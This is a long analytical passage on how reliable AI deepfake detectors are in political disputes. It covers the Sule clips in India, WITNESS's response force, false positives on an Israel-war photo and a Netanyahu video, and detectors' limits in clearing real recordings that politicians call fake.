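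Hiya's specialists later examined the three clips that the tools had flagged. They split each file into four-second pieces, many of which scored low for authenticity. They also heard pauses that suggested someone had joined several generated segments, and changes in a single speaker's voice that natural speech wouldn't produce, according to Oneindia's *AI Voice Cloning Suspected In Leaked Audio Clips Involving Supriya Sule*, which summarises a report by India Today. The Patole clip would have provided only one full four-second piece.

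Together, these results are good evidence that the three longer clips were synthetic. The main gap is that none of these reports describes testing genuine recordings of Sule, Gupta or Mehta with the same tools. If real voice notes from Sule, sent over the same app, also scored 3%, that score would not be evidence of a fake.

Patil had named the person who he said had sent him the files, which gave the authorities a better lead than any detector. Free Press Journal's *CBI completes questioning of Gaurav Mehta* reported that India's Central Bureau of Investigation questioned Mehta as a witness over two days. Sule filed a complaint with the Election Commission and the cybercrime police. There appears to have been no official finding on who made the clips. In October 2026, the BJP was on the other side of a similar dispute in the same state. *Manoj Jarange-Patil ₹500 Crore Audio Clip Row* (Mhamunkar,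 2026) reported that the party called a recording about an alleged payment of 500 crore rupees (5 billion) AI-generated, and that the police set up a three-member team to investigate. The recording's authenticity was still unverified.

### Does agreement among tools add evidence?

The DAU is one of the few standing programs that combine detectors with human experts. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian fact-checkers' association, set it up with support from Meta, and the unit's WhatsApp tipline opened to the public on March 25, 2024 in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, according to TVNews4U (2024). Raina (2024), who heads the unit, describes its procedure in *Year of elections*. Staff review each audio or video file that arrives. If they suspect AI, they run several detectors, some free and some from partner companies. If at least three detectors indicate AI manipulation, staff send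 the file to outside forensic and detection specialists. The unit then publishes a report and sends it to the person who submitted the file.

The DAU's three-tool rule is a sensible way to ration experts' time, but three flags are not three independent confirmations.

Take three tools like the earlier hypothetical one, which catches 90% of fakes and whose flag multiplies the odds that a file is fake by 18. If they made all their mistakes independently, three flags would multiply the odds by about 5,800. Now suppose that 2% of real files have some feature, such as heavy compression, that causes all three tools to flag them, while the tools' remaining errors are independent. All three then flag about 2% of real files and 73% of fakes:

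**0.73 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 36**

Three flags now multiply the odds that a file is fake by only twice as much as one flag does. Starting from even odds, one flag raises the probability of a fake to about 95%, and three raise it to about 97%. Adding more tools with the same blind spot can never push the multiplier above 50, because they would all still flag that 2% of real files.

The same caution applies to the Sule clip. The four services returned at least ten scores, because DeepFake-O-Meter and TrueMedia each ran several detectors, and every score pointed to AI. Unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to produce that agreement, but the tools could all have reacted to the same feature of a real voice note. The newsrooms' articles were not separate confirmations either, since most of them relied on the same DAU tests. BOOM also ran TrueMedia itself, but a second run of one service adds little evidence.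 Even the report from Hiya's specialists rested partly on the company's own classifiers, and a Hiya tool had already flagged the clips. The specialists' observations about joined segments and shifting voices were more valuable because they came from a different kind of examination.

Tools with shared blind spots can also pass the same fake as real. Under the rule Raina describes, a fake flagged by fewer than three tools doesn't go to specialists, even though that is where they would be most useful. The Patole clip would not have been sent on under this rule. Fact-checkers could reduce the problem by also sending specialists some politically important files of the kinds the tools are known to handle badly, including very short ones and those in poorly covered languages.

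The unit can sometimes get evidence that doesn't depend on detectors. Raina says it referred clips to ElevenLabs, which then banned a series of users for misusing its voice generator. If a company can match a clip to a customer's account, that is much stronger evidence than a detector's score.

Tattle, an Indian group that builds tools against online misinformation, has since organised the unit's records for public release. One difficulty it lists in *What is the DAU* (2026) is that detectors can contradict one another. Researchers could use the records to count how often this happens, but to measure error rates they would also need to know whether each file is real or AI-generated, and for many of the files that will never be known.

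### The caseload of WITNESS's response force

Most disputes that go to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force come from places that detector companies don't consider their main markets. WITNESS launched the force in March 2023, and about 40 research and commercial experts analysed dozens of clips during its pilot, according to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*.

WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* summarises about two years of cases handled by its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Audio made up 64% of the cases, video 31% and images 5%. In 36% of the cases, the detectors gave unreliable results or failed to resolve the case, even though the force had access to some of the most advanced tools. In 33% of the cases, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing related accounts.

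The 36% includes results that experts considered too uncertain to use, and the cases are probably harder than average, so it isn't an error rate. The remaining 64% can't be counted as correct verdicts either, because many of the files had no known origin to check the verdicts against. The overview also doesn't give the number of cases, so it's unclear how much the percentages might shift by chance.

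In *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (2025), anlen describes a leaked recording in which a former Cambodian prime minister supposedly ordered an assassination. Some tools couldn't process it because they didn't support Khmer, the national language, and background noise and heavy compression interfered with detection. In Sudan, a walkie-talkie transmission seemed to capture military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. The detectors had never been trained on walkie-talkie audio, and the analysts reported low confidence instead of choosing a verdict. That was the responsible outcome for allegations this serious, but it left the people who had asked no closer to knowing whether the orders were real.

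A video of a former president of Ghana also produced uncertain results. The force's experts thought compression and the subject's darker skin together might have misled the tools. This is plausible, but anlen describes no comparison with a cleaner copy or with similar footage of a lighter-skinned person, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. In another Ghanaian case, a candidate dismissed footage of a real event as a deepfake.

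Access to better tools can matter, as it did with an image that seemed to show Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, posing with the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. Analysts had two versions, one they suspected was the original and one they suspected had been manipulated. Public detectors gave conflicting and inconclusive results on them. anlen reports that more advanced tools resolved the matter with high confidence, but doesn't describe any separate proof that those tools were right.

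Better access wasn't enough in a Ukrainian case. Pro-Russian accounts circulated an image of a soldier who had lost several limbs and claimed he was giving a Nazi salute. The force's teams got conflicting results from different detectors. They reached a conclusion by tracing the accounts, looking for images in a similar style and using other image-analysis tools.

WITNESS drew on these cases to write TRIED, a set of six criteria for detectors that it calls a benchmark, although it doesn't produce a score. A good detector should work on the compressed and noisy files that people encounter, and it should explain its results and limits instead of giving only a percentage. Its intended users should be able to afford and operate it. Its training data should cover different languages and populations, and its developers should keep updating and retesting it. It should also fit into a wider investigation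 that includes other evidence. Some of the force's teams have already updated their models to cope with background noise after cases from Sudan, India and Nigeria.

### Why the tools do worse on these files

Practitioners broadly agree on why detectors fail. In WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024), Sam Gregory of WITNESS said that developers had prioritized US-accented English and faces common in the Western world in their training data. Many early detectors were also trained on high-quality media. Gregory said that noise in a recording or social media compression of a video could cause false positives or false negatives in some models. Richard Ngamita, founder of Thraets, which studies digital threats in Africa, added that cheap phones produce lower-quality pictures and videos, which further reduce the models' accuracy.

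Noise and music are a particular problem for audio detection because forgers can add them deliberately. Jency Jacob, BOOM's managing editor, said at a conference covered by Rappler that tools struggled to recognise cloned voices once someone had mixed in ambient sound or music. He also estimated that voice clones made up more than 70% of the AI-generated disinformation in India's 2024 national election. Raina wrote that the DAU saw few full deepfakes during that campaign and many more videos with synthetic soundtracks, which are harder to identify when noise or music covers the speech.

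This evidence comes from experienced people, but little of it comes from controlled measurement. Gregory put most tools' confidence at 85% to 90% and said it plummets for people who aren't white or aren't speaking English, but WIRED's article cites no test for either claim. WITNESS recorded limitations its experts raised, including poor quality, unrepresentative training data and background noise. Individual problems came up in between 11% and 39% of cases, and the experts judged that such problems had directly affected the detectors' results in 31%. These percentages are based on expert opinion and can't separate the effects of language from those of noise, because a file like the Cambodian recording had several problems at once.

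In *A Look at Open-Source Deepfake Detection*, Shah and Vaidya describe a small trial of models from DeepFake-O-Meter on Indian examples they knew to be synthetic. One audio model failed to flag cloned voices of Narendra Modi and Arvind Kejriwal, another prominent politician. Another model gave indecisive results on two clips from a speech generator built for Indian languages. Shah and Vaidya concluded that audio models trained on clean, controlled recordings did poorly on real-world material. These results are more useful than most of the political cases because the right answers were known, but a handful of clips can't establish an error rate. Without matching English clips, the trial also can't show that language was the cause. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need real and cloned speech in several languages, with the clones made by the same generator and all the clips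 sent through the same phones and apps.

Before Ghana's election in December 2024, the West African fact-checking organisation Dubawa used Hive, Resemble AI and Deepware to test viral recordings attributed to the two main presidential candidates. The results were too inconsistent to rely on, so its staff compared the recordings with earlier interviews and concluded from the speech patterns and intonation that they had been manipulated. Kunle Adebajo, head of investigations at the Nigerian outlet HumAngle, advised colleagues to test each tool on one file they know is authentic and one they know is AI-generated before using it on a disputed recording. Two files are too few to measure accuracy, but if they match the disputed clip in speaker, language and sound quality, they can reveal a tool that labels everything fake or everything real. The published checks on the Sule clip lacked this control.

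Expert analysis is the usual alternative, but it's expensive or slow for many who need it. WIRED reported that commercial detectors such as Reality Defender's can cost too much for researchers like Ngamita, whose team sends files to a European university for checking. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, founder of the Tech Global Institute, a think tank, told WIRED that a confident answer takes at least a few weeks. Chioma Iruke of the Centre for Democracy and Development said that learning a speaker's habits well enough to assess a recording can take a week, or sometimes months.

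AFP needed six hours for the Slovak recording, and the DAU's members needed less than a day for the Maharashtra clips. Both were fast by these standards, but they published after the files had spread. Alam's article appeared just before 6 pm Indian time on the day Maharashtra voted. Some journalists don't publish at all. Elizabeth Ogunbamowo, a Dubawa fact-checker, said she had abandoned some audio claims during Nigeria's 2023 election because she couldn't be sure of them. She also said other journalists had reached verdicts on audio with a tool meant for video.

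## When have detectors called real pictures and videos fake?

The two best-documented cases of detectors calling real media fake come from wars in the Middle East, but people use the same public tools in election and fraud disputes. AI or Not flagged a real photograph from Israel as fake in October 2023, five months before it wrongly called the Biden robocall "likely human." Hive, one of the services fact-checkers used on the Maharashtra clips, reportedly flagged a real video of Israel's prime minister as fake in March 2026.

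### The photograph of a burned child

On October 12, 2023, five days after Hamas attacked Israel, Israel's official account on X published three photographs. Two showed different angles of what Israel said was the burned body of a baby, and the third showed another dead child. People were already arguing over an earlier claim that Hamas had beheaded 40 babies. The White House had withdrawn that claim, and nobody had published evidence for it.

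The American commentator Ben Shapiro reposted one of the pictures of the burned body. That afternoon, according to 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*, the influencer Jackson Hinkle posted a screenshot in which the detector AI or Not labelled the picture AI-generated. The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023) reported that Hinkle's post had more than 21 million views before it came down.

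The error then appeared on X in a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate. The note said that AI had generated the image. Poynter (2023) reported that the note was wrong and had since disappeared. By 5 am UTC on October 13, a user had already proposed a new note saying that the one on Shapiro's post was gone, according to Birdwatch Archive (2023), a public record of these notes.

Hany Farid, who later reviewed the Biden robocall, found no sign of AI generation in the picture. He told 404 Media that image generators of the time had trouble with straight lines and highly structured shapes, but that a table leg and its screw looked right here. The shadows of a man's fingers, a white sheet and an apparent gurney were also consistent with a light source overhead. His own classifiers rated the photograph as real, though he didn't treat that as decisive. He couldn't tell when it was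 taken or whether it showed a person, and he said the latter was a question for a coroner.

Atienza (*Post Falsely Claim Image Of Burned Israeli Child Are AI Generated*), the broadcaster DW (*Fact check*, 2023) and the security company Adversa AI (*Aljazeera Fake News Investigation*) also ran the photograph through detectors.

| Tool | Who ran it | Date in 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | Hinkle, in the screenshot | October 12 | AI-generated |
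| AI or Not | 404 Media | October | AI-generated |
| AI or Not | Several X users, according to Birdwatch Archive | By October 13 | Not AI-generated |
| AI or Not | Adversa AI | By October 16 | Not AI-generated |
| AI or Not | DW | By November 10 | Not AI-generated; poor image quality |
| Four other detectors | 404 Media | October | Not AI-generated |
| Hive | Atienza | Not stated | Made by a human |
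| Hive | DW | By November 10 | Genuine |

Adversa AI doubted that Hinkle's screenshot was genuine. The screenshot was dated August 20, 2023, seven weeks before the attack, and AI or Not's current site didn't print dates on results. Adversa suggested that Hinkle might have pasted the photograph over an older result. Adversa had taken a side in the war (its post ends with the hashtag #StandForIsrael), but the date is a fair reason for suspicion. However, 404 Media's reporter got the same verdict from the tool, and AI or Not publicly corrected the finding instead of denying that its tool had produced it. The tool therefore very probably did call the photograph AI-generated, although nobody has explained the date.

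In its correction, AI or Not called the result "inconclusive" because the image was compressed and someone had altered it to hide identifying details. The company also said it had refined the detector. That change, or small differences between the copies people uploaded, could explain why later runs gave different results.

The hidden details are a more convincing reason than the compression, of the two the company gave. The other two photographs in Israel's post had presumably gone through similar compression, and AI or Not labeled both real when 404 Media tried them. A month earlier, Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* (2023) had found that compression mostly caused the opposite error, with the tool labeling seven of ten compressed Midjourney images real. It flagged none of seven compressed real photographs as AI, though one result was inconclusive, and it flagged two of three compressed paintings.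 Birdwatch Archive records one X user's claim that a pixelated label in the photograph caused the error, and that the result was inconclusive without those pixels. The claim fits the other evidence, but nobody else seems to have published the same test.

In November 2026, after the false verdict had been corrected, OECD's *AI-Generated Image Shared as War Propaganda in Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023) still described the picture as "confirmed as fake by detection tools". It is an AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, which carries a warning that its summaries don't represent the organisation's official views.

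### Netanyahu's café video

After the United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Some people concluded that the whole video of his March 12 address was AI-generated because he seemed to have six fingers in one low-quality frame. On March 15 he replied with a clip from the Sataf café near Jerusalem, in which he joked about the rumours and held up his hands to the camera.

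X users ran the new clip through Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated. They posted the result as proof that Netanyahu had been killed, according to Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, an audit for the company NewsGuard. *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that Tasnim, a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, also published a screenshot of a detector result in an article declaring the video fake. Grok, X's chatbot, called it a deepfake too, citing the level of the coffee in the cup. Grok is a general chatbot, so its answer isn't evidence of how detectors perform, but many users probably took it as a second confirmation.

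Ordinary checks showed that the video was real. The café posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, matched the beams and shelves in the clip to those in a September 2025 video of the café. That match couldn't date the visit. Some people insisted that a screen on the counter showed 2024, but a clearer view showed 2026. On March 17, Netanyahu appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, in another video.

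Forensic tools gave less clear results. GetReal Security, a detection company that Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the clip's picture or sound, while researchers at Northwestern University told Tuquero that their analysis gave mixed results. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM sent the clip to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passed it to three expert teams. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that some of the teams' tools flagged odd pixels around the coffee cup. The experts attributed these to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and none of the three teams found significant evidence of manipulation.

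The reason for Hive's high score is unknown. NewsGuard infers that someone had applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background. The experts WITNESS consulted thought the blur and smooth skin probably came from a phone's portrait mode. These explanations are compatible, but neither comes from a test on the original file, and Hive didn't answer NewsGuard's two emails. A simple check would be to film the same scene with portrait mode on and off, then run both clips through Hive. The 96.9% score comes from users' posts, and NewsGuard doesn't describe repeating the run.

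A score of 96.9% wouldn't have justified the conclusion even if it had been well calibrated. If Hive had calibrated its scores on a collection that was half fake, a score of 96.9% would multiply the odds of a fake by about 31. Someone who thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a government had faked its leader's visit to a named café, whose staff could contradict it, should have raised that estimate to about 3% after seeing the score. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates wartime media, similarly told Chowdhury that calling a video from an official government account AI-generated needs much stronger proof than saying the same of a random TikTok clip.

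The rumour was already circulating on March 9, so the detector's score didn't start it. Tuquero cites a monitoring service that counted the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and March 17. Nobody has measured how many people the score persuaded.

### False accusations in elections

People have made the same kind of accusation in election disputes, but few cases are well documented. In February 2025, social media users accused Mark Carney, then running to lead Canada's Liberal Party, of using AI to enlarge the crowd in a campaign photograph. Some cited online detectors, according to CBC's *Did Mark Carney's campaign post an AI-generated photo?*. The posts had hundreds of thousands of views in total. CBC compared the accusation to "similar false claims" about the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre.

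During the 2024 US campaign, a post with 1.7 million impressions showed a detector rating a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally as 92% likely to be artificial. In *Disconnected from reality*, Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright (2024) point out that several fact-checkers had found the photograph authentic. They conclude that either the tool was wrong or someone had given it a different picture.

In July 2024, shortly after withdrawing from the presidential race, Biden phoned in to an event at Harris's campaign headquarters. An X user then posted a video in which ElevenLabs' classifier appeared to rate the call 98% likely to be AI-generated. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2024), the video had 5 million views and added to conspiracy theories that Biden was dead. ElevenLabs replied that the user had run a different clip through the classifier.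 If so, the user faked the demonstration and the detector made no mistake. DW pointed to longer footage of the event, in which Biden stayed on the line and chatted with Harris.

Jacobs and colleagues also examined 300 randomly chosen posts that mentioned AI and the election. Users who judged whether something was real got it wrong 52% of the time, more often by calling real material AI-generated than by accepting a fake. It's unclear how often detectors contributed, because the article puts the share of wrong judgments involving detectors or amateur investigative techniques at 13% in its key findings but 58% in its main text.

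Many false accusations don't involve a detector. Donald Trump didn't rely on one when he claimed in August 2024 that a crowd greeting Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fake. ABC News' *Trump falsely claims a crowd photo from Harris' campaign rally in Detroit* explains that reporters and photographers had been on the tarmac. The claim about Netanyahu's six fingers came from people studying a blurry frame, and better detectors wouldn't have prevented either accusation.

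There seems to be no well-documented election or fraud case in which a detector's false positive led an authority to investigate someone or a platform to remove genuine material. The closest is the Community Note on Shapiro's post, which labelled a real picture fake but left it online. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because platforms and banks rarely publish the scores behind individual decisions, so a person whose upload disappears may never learn that a detector played a part. False positives do occur. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool had flagged five apparently real images shared by politicians, and *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) describes the harm to musicians on streaming services.

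### Why real files can look fake

Ordinary processing can make a real file look more like the fakes in a detector's training data. Compression removes fine texture and can leave smooth patches or blocky edges. Blurring a face or pixelating a label creates a region that no lens would produce. In portrait mode, a phone uses software to blur the background behind a person, and many phones also smooth skin and combine several exposures. A detector that has learned to associate smooth surfaces or artificial blur with AI may flag these files as fake.

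Rawad Baroud, chief executive of the detection company ZeroGPT, told Blachez and colleagues that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause false positives. "News images from conflict zones can often contain several of these qualities," he said. Vendors have an interest in blaming the file. NewsGuard's own test is consistent with his claim, however, as three of five tools flagged at least one real news photograph from the Iran war.

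AI or Not also made mistakes on excellent photographs, so poor quality can't be the whole explanation. Bellingcat gave it 20 entries from photography competitions, and it flagged six as AI-generated. These were mostly sharp, detailed, high-resolution pictures with striking colours, and several had unusual lighting. Bellingcat couldn't say why the tool failed on them, but they may have looked like the polished images that generators often produce.

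Sometimes a detector flags a real picture because it was edited with AI. Dennis Ng, co-founder of the detection company ScamAI, told NewsGuard that his model will classify a real picture as AI-manipulated if it detects an AI filter. By that standard, a flag on a photograph with an AI-blurred background is correct. But a user who wants to know whether the event happened will wrongly conclude that it didn't, particularly if the result doesn't distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented one.

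### What a screenshot leaves out

Hinkle's post and the posts about Netanyahu made a provisional result look final. AI or Not warned on its website that the tool "may produce inaccurate results", but someone who sees only a picture of the verdict can easily miss the warning. A screenshot also can't prove which file the user uploaded, as the fake test of Biden's call showed, and it doesn't change when the company corrects its tool. By November 2023, AI or Not no longer labeled the burned-child photograph AI-generated, but Hinkle's audience had already seen the earlier result.

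Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can also try it on several detectors and post a screenshot of only the result that calls it fake. Viewers can't tell how many other results were left out. Suppose five detectors each wrongly flag 5% of real files. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags the photograph is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten detectors, it is about 40%. These figures would be lower if the detectors tended to make mistakes on the same files, but trying several copies of the photograph with different crops and compression could raise them again.

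Even an uncertain score can be used to discredit a real picture. 404 Media tested a free detector on a real New York Times photograph of a Palestinian journalist killed in Gaza, and the detector rated it 52% likely to be artificial. That is close to chance, but someone who wanted to call the picture fake could truthfully report that the detector had rated it more likely artificial than real. Farid called this use of detectors "a second level of disinformation".

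### The companies' defence

Detection companies reply that they never meant their tools to settle such questions alone. Baroud told NewsGuard that users should combine a detector's result with source checks, reverse image searches, metadata, publication history and reporting on the context. Henry Ajder, a specialist in manipulated media, agrees that detectors can help alongside other tools, but told The New York Times that they are dangerous when people treat them as the final word.

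This is good advice. Farid ran classifiers on the photograph of the burned child but also analyzed its shapes and shadows. The three teams that examined the café video investigated the anomalies their tools had flagged before reaching a verdict. If they had accepted every flag, they might have repeated the mistake.

Telling people to consult other evidence is weaker as a defence of the products. AI or Not advertises 98.9% accuracy and ScamAI calls its accuracy industry-leading, which encourages people to trust a result by itself. The companies also offer quick verdicts to members of the public who may have no other evidence and no training in how to find it. The advice doesn't help when people have already chosen their conclusion, either. Hagin told Chowdhury that people who learned the six-finger claim was false moved on to the next supposed clue.

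AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, told the Times that the company had considered whether it was "causing more confusion, more chaos" and had decided to keep the service running. It was also working on a way to show users which parts of an image looked suspicious. That might have helped with the burned-child photograph, if the tool had pointed to a pixelated label. Returning "inconclusive" for masked or badly compressed files would help more, since the company itself reached that verdict after the screenshot had spread. Vendors could also give each result a public page that identifies the exact file and shows any later correction. Forgers could still fake screenshots, but readers could check them against that page.

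## Can a detector clear a real recording that a politician calls fake?

People who called Netanyahu's café video fake could at least point to a detector's score. Politicians who dismiss a damaging recording often leave it to others to prove that it's real. Detectors are poorly suited to that task because a file can be fake even when a detector finds no trace of AI in it.

In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by calling a real recording fake. The denial sounds plausible because convincing fakes exist. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), writing for WITNESS, report that a third of the cases sent to its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in 2024 involved politicians who called authentic material AI-generated. The force mostly sees hard cases, so the share may be very different among political denials in general.

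### Why a clean result proves so little

A forger can use an impersonator or editing instead of AI, as someone may have done with the Starmer clips. A detector can't be expected to flag either method.

Suppose a reporter thinks there is a 50% chance that a recording is genuine, a 25% chance that it's AI-made and a 25% chance that someone faked it without AI. The reporter then checks it with the hypothetical tool that catches 90% of AI-made files and wrongly flags 5% of others. If the tool doesn't flag the recording, the chance that it's AI-made falls to about 3%. But the chance that it's genuine rises only to about 64%, and the chance that it was faked without AI also rises, to about 32%. Even a perfect AI detector would raise the chance of a genuine recording only to about 67%.

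Poor sound makes a clean result even weaker evidence. If the tool catches only 40% of fakes on noisy phone audio, a clean result lowers the odds that AI made the file by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 9.5, so the result is hardly worth reporting.

This gap appears in real cases. Hive gave a video of Donald Trump reacting to Charlie Kirk's death a 0.2% likelihood of AI, but EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* noted a jumping shadow that suggested an ordinary cut. In India, experts ruled out a deepfake in a 57-second recording attributed to Nara Bhuvaneswari, the wife of a prominent politician. In *Bhuvaneswari's Audio*, NewsMeter still couldn't identify the recording's source and pointed to a sudden change in acoustics that might indicate tampering. Wojciak and anlen's *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025) describes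 a call in which a Georgian archimandrite seemed to withdraw his support for protests. Fact-checkers asked WITNESS's force whether the voice was AI and, separately, whether it was really his.

anlen and Wojciak consider it inherently harder to prove that nobody manipulated a file than to find a manipulation. One garbled sign can expose a fake picture, but no single detail can rule out every way of faking one. Detectors can also make things worse by supporting a false denial. anlen and Wojciak mention an authentic video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar, that online detectors wrongly flagged as fake.

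### The Thiagarajan recordings

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led the BJP in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second recording of a voice he attributed to the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan. The speaker seemed to accuse members of Thiagarajan's party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the recording "fabricated" and "machine-generated". On April 25 Annamalai released a clearer 56-second clip in which the minister seemed to disparage his party and praise the BJP. Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang" and objected that nobody had claimed to be the source of the clips.

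WITNESS's force arranged three independent examinations for Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023).

| Team | Noisy clip, 26 seconds | Clear clip, 56 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Inconclusive | Authentic; its detector was 87% confident |
| University of Naples Federico II | Matched his voice at first, then less well, possibly because of noise | Authentic throughout |
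| Reality Defender | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The Naples result on the clear clip is the strongest evidence. Luisa Verdoliva's team collected 50 minutes of clean audio from three of Thiagarajan's speeches and measured how much each clip differed from it. Because the test compared the clip with Thiagarajan's own speech, it might expose an impersonator as well as a clone. A close match still isn't proof that a clip is real, because two ElevenLabs clones passed for the real speaker in the Czech voice examination.

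DeepMedia's main argument was that it would be extremely difficult to produce such convincing English in that southern Indian accent with text-to-speech software. This was reasonable in 2023, but the argument becomes weaker with each new generator. Reality Defender noted that the clear clip had broken sentences and filler words, as natural conversation does. In the noisy clip, it noticed missing words, as if voice-conversion software had failed to pronounce them, though a bad recording can also lose words.

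According to South First's *Desperate attempt by blackmail gang, says PTR, deems new audio a deepfake*, Thiagarajan attached two technical analyses to a statement and wrote that they clearly showed the clip wasn't authentic. Both analyses were of the noisy clip, on which the independent teams disagreed. Swarajya's *BJP files shared by DMK supporters is cut copy paste fabricated audio* reported that Annamalai responded that he was ready to prove legally that his audio was real. The original file, or the person who recorded it, would have been more useful than either man's assurances.

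The clear clip is therefore probably Thiagarajan's voice, though someone could have cut the conversation to change its meaning. It remains unclear whether the noisy clip is genuine. If the clear one is genuine, the noisy one is more likely to be too, because both came from Annamalai. But a forger might have paired a fake with a real recording to make the fake more believable.

### The Harris crowd photograph

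Trump's claim about Kamala Harris's crowd was much easier to check, because thousands of people attended the rally. Harris held it at an airport hangar near Detroit on August 7, 2024. Four days later, Trump wrote that there had been "nobody at the plane" and that she had "A.I.'d" a picture of the crowd. Her campaign replied that a staff member had taken the photograph and nobody had modified it with AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump, railing about crowd sizes, falsely claims a photo from a Harris* (2024).

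Hany Farid ran the photograph through two models trained to recognise AI-generated images, and neither detected evidence of AI. He told PolitiFact that he had "no doubt that the photo is real" (*Why Trump's claim that the Harris campaign used AI*). CBS News reported that he also found none of the usual signs of AI in the lettering on the placards and the plane.

Farid's analysis answered the accusation about the photograph, but Trump had also claimed that the crowd didn't exist. A campaign could retouch a picture of a real crowd, and an unaltered picture could make a small crowd look large. The best evidence that the crowd existed came from people who didn't work for Harris. An Associated Press reporter saw the crowd, according to the agency's story in the Manila Bulletin. Joffe-Block (2024), in *Why false claims ... matter*, included a picture of the rally that an NPR colleague had taken.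 KGTV's *Fact or Fiction* cited many videos of the event.

Witnesses could also explain an oddity in the photo, which a detector score would not have done. Sceptics had noticed that the plane's engine didn't reflect the crowd. Andrew Harnik, who photographed the event for Getty Images, thought the plane and the crowd were probably farther apart than they looked, according to AAP's *US candidate Kamala Harris's rally crowd photos not altered with AI*.

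None of this confirms the campaign's figure of 15,000 people. A local television channel reported "thousands", which was enough to refute Trump.

### The Ghanaian excavator promise

On September 8, 2024, Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the vice-presidential candidate of Ghana's governing party, spoke to chiefs and residents in the mining town of Bogoso. In a video of the event, he seemed to promise to return excavators that the government had seized from illegal miners. Tenkoramaa (2024) reported the pledge as news in *Galamsey* on September 11.

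WITNESS's later accounts, including anlen's, describe the candidate himself dismissing the video as a deepfake. But the denials published at the time came from his spokesman, Fiifi Boafo, who called it "doctored". In Graphic Online's *Video of what NAPO said in Bogoso about 'galamsey' circulating on Tiktok* (2024), the campaign said its full 20-minute recording didn't contain the promise. Boafo dared whoever had filmed the clip to come forward with the full footage, according to Adom Online's *Seized excavators*. He also told Adom Online that someone had added "a specific part" to the video.

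This distinction affects which test to use. An inserted passage could be a voice clone, but it could also be the candidate's own words from another speech, which an AI detector might not flag.

The broadcaster GHOne first asked two sign-language interpreters to read the signing of the interpreter beside the candidate in the video, but their readings differed. Journalists then compared several uploads shot from different angles and heard the same words in each. Finally, four expert teams from WITNESS's force, only two of which used detectors, examined the footage and found no evidence of AI manipulation.

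The different angles are the best evidence that the clips are real. Someone who inserted a sentence into one clip would have had to insert it into the others and match it to the candidate's lips and hands from each side. The sound is weaker evidence, because several videos could share one doctored recording, and Agunwa and Cobbinah don't mention whether each upload had its own soundtrack. Comparing the echo and crowd noise in each would help settle this, as would playing the campaign's 20-minute video beside the viral clips.

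All four teams also argued that AI couldn't yet generate a whole body from several angles with lips, sound and gestures perfectly synchronised. That argument soon became dated. By December 2025, Wojciak and anlen described new video generators that produced longer scenes with synchronised motion and speech.

### The Makerfield pictures

In June 2026 a picture spread during a parliamentary by-election in Makerfield, in north-west England. It showed people with campaign material for Rob Kenyon, the candidate for the right-wing party Reform UK, standing next to a man with a sign that read "I would rather vote for Jimmy Savile than Labour". Savile, a television presenter, was a serial sex abuser.

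A nearly identical picture then appeared, showing the man holding a banner with Kenyon's face on it. Lee Anderson, a Reform MP, shared it as "the original picture" and mocked people for believing "the fake version". The party's North Liverpool branch also shared it, with a warning about "fake malicious AI communications". Whoever made the Kenyon picture had created false evidence that the Savile picture was a forgery, which went further than simply denying it was real.

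Siwei Lyu examined both pictures for Full Fact's *Row over 'Jimmy Savile' banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026). He concluded that someone had used AI to replace the banner in the Kenyon picture. The edit also blurred an arrow logo on a neighbouring sign and garbled the lettering on a window. He found no evidence of manipulation in the Savile picture, and Full Fact found no AI watermark in it.

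Lyu's finding removed the main reason to doubt the Savile picture, but it didn't show that the picture was genuine. Somebody could have made both versions from another photograph in which the man held something else. Full Fact couldn't reach anyone in the picture directly, and the Facebook account that seemed to have posted it was gone.

On June 18 Lilian Rogers, one of the Reform councillors pictured, apologised on Facebook. She wrote that a resident had asked for a quick picture with a homemade sign, and that she had seen the sign without realising its implications. Rogers was there, and because the apology embarrassed her and her party, she had every reason to say so if AI had invented the sign. Her account more reliably confirmed that the sign existed than any analysis of the pixels could.

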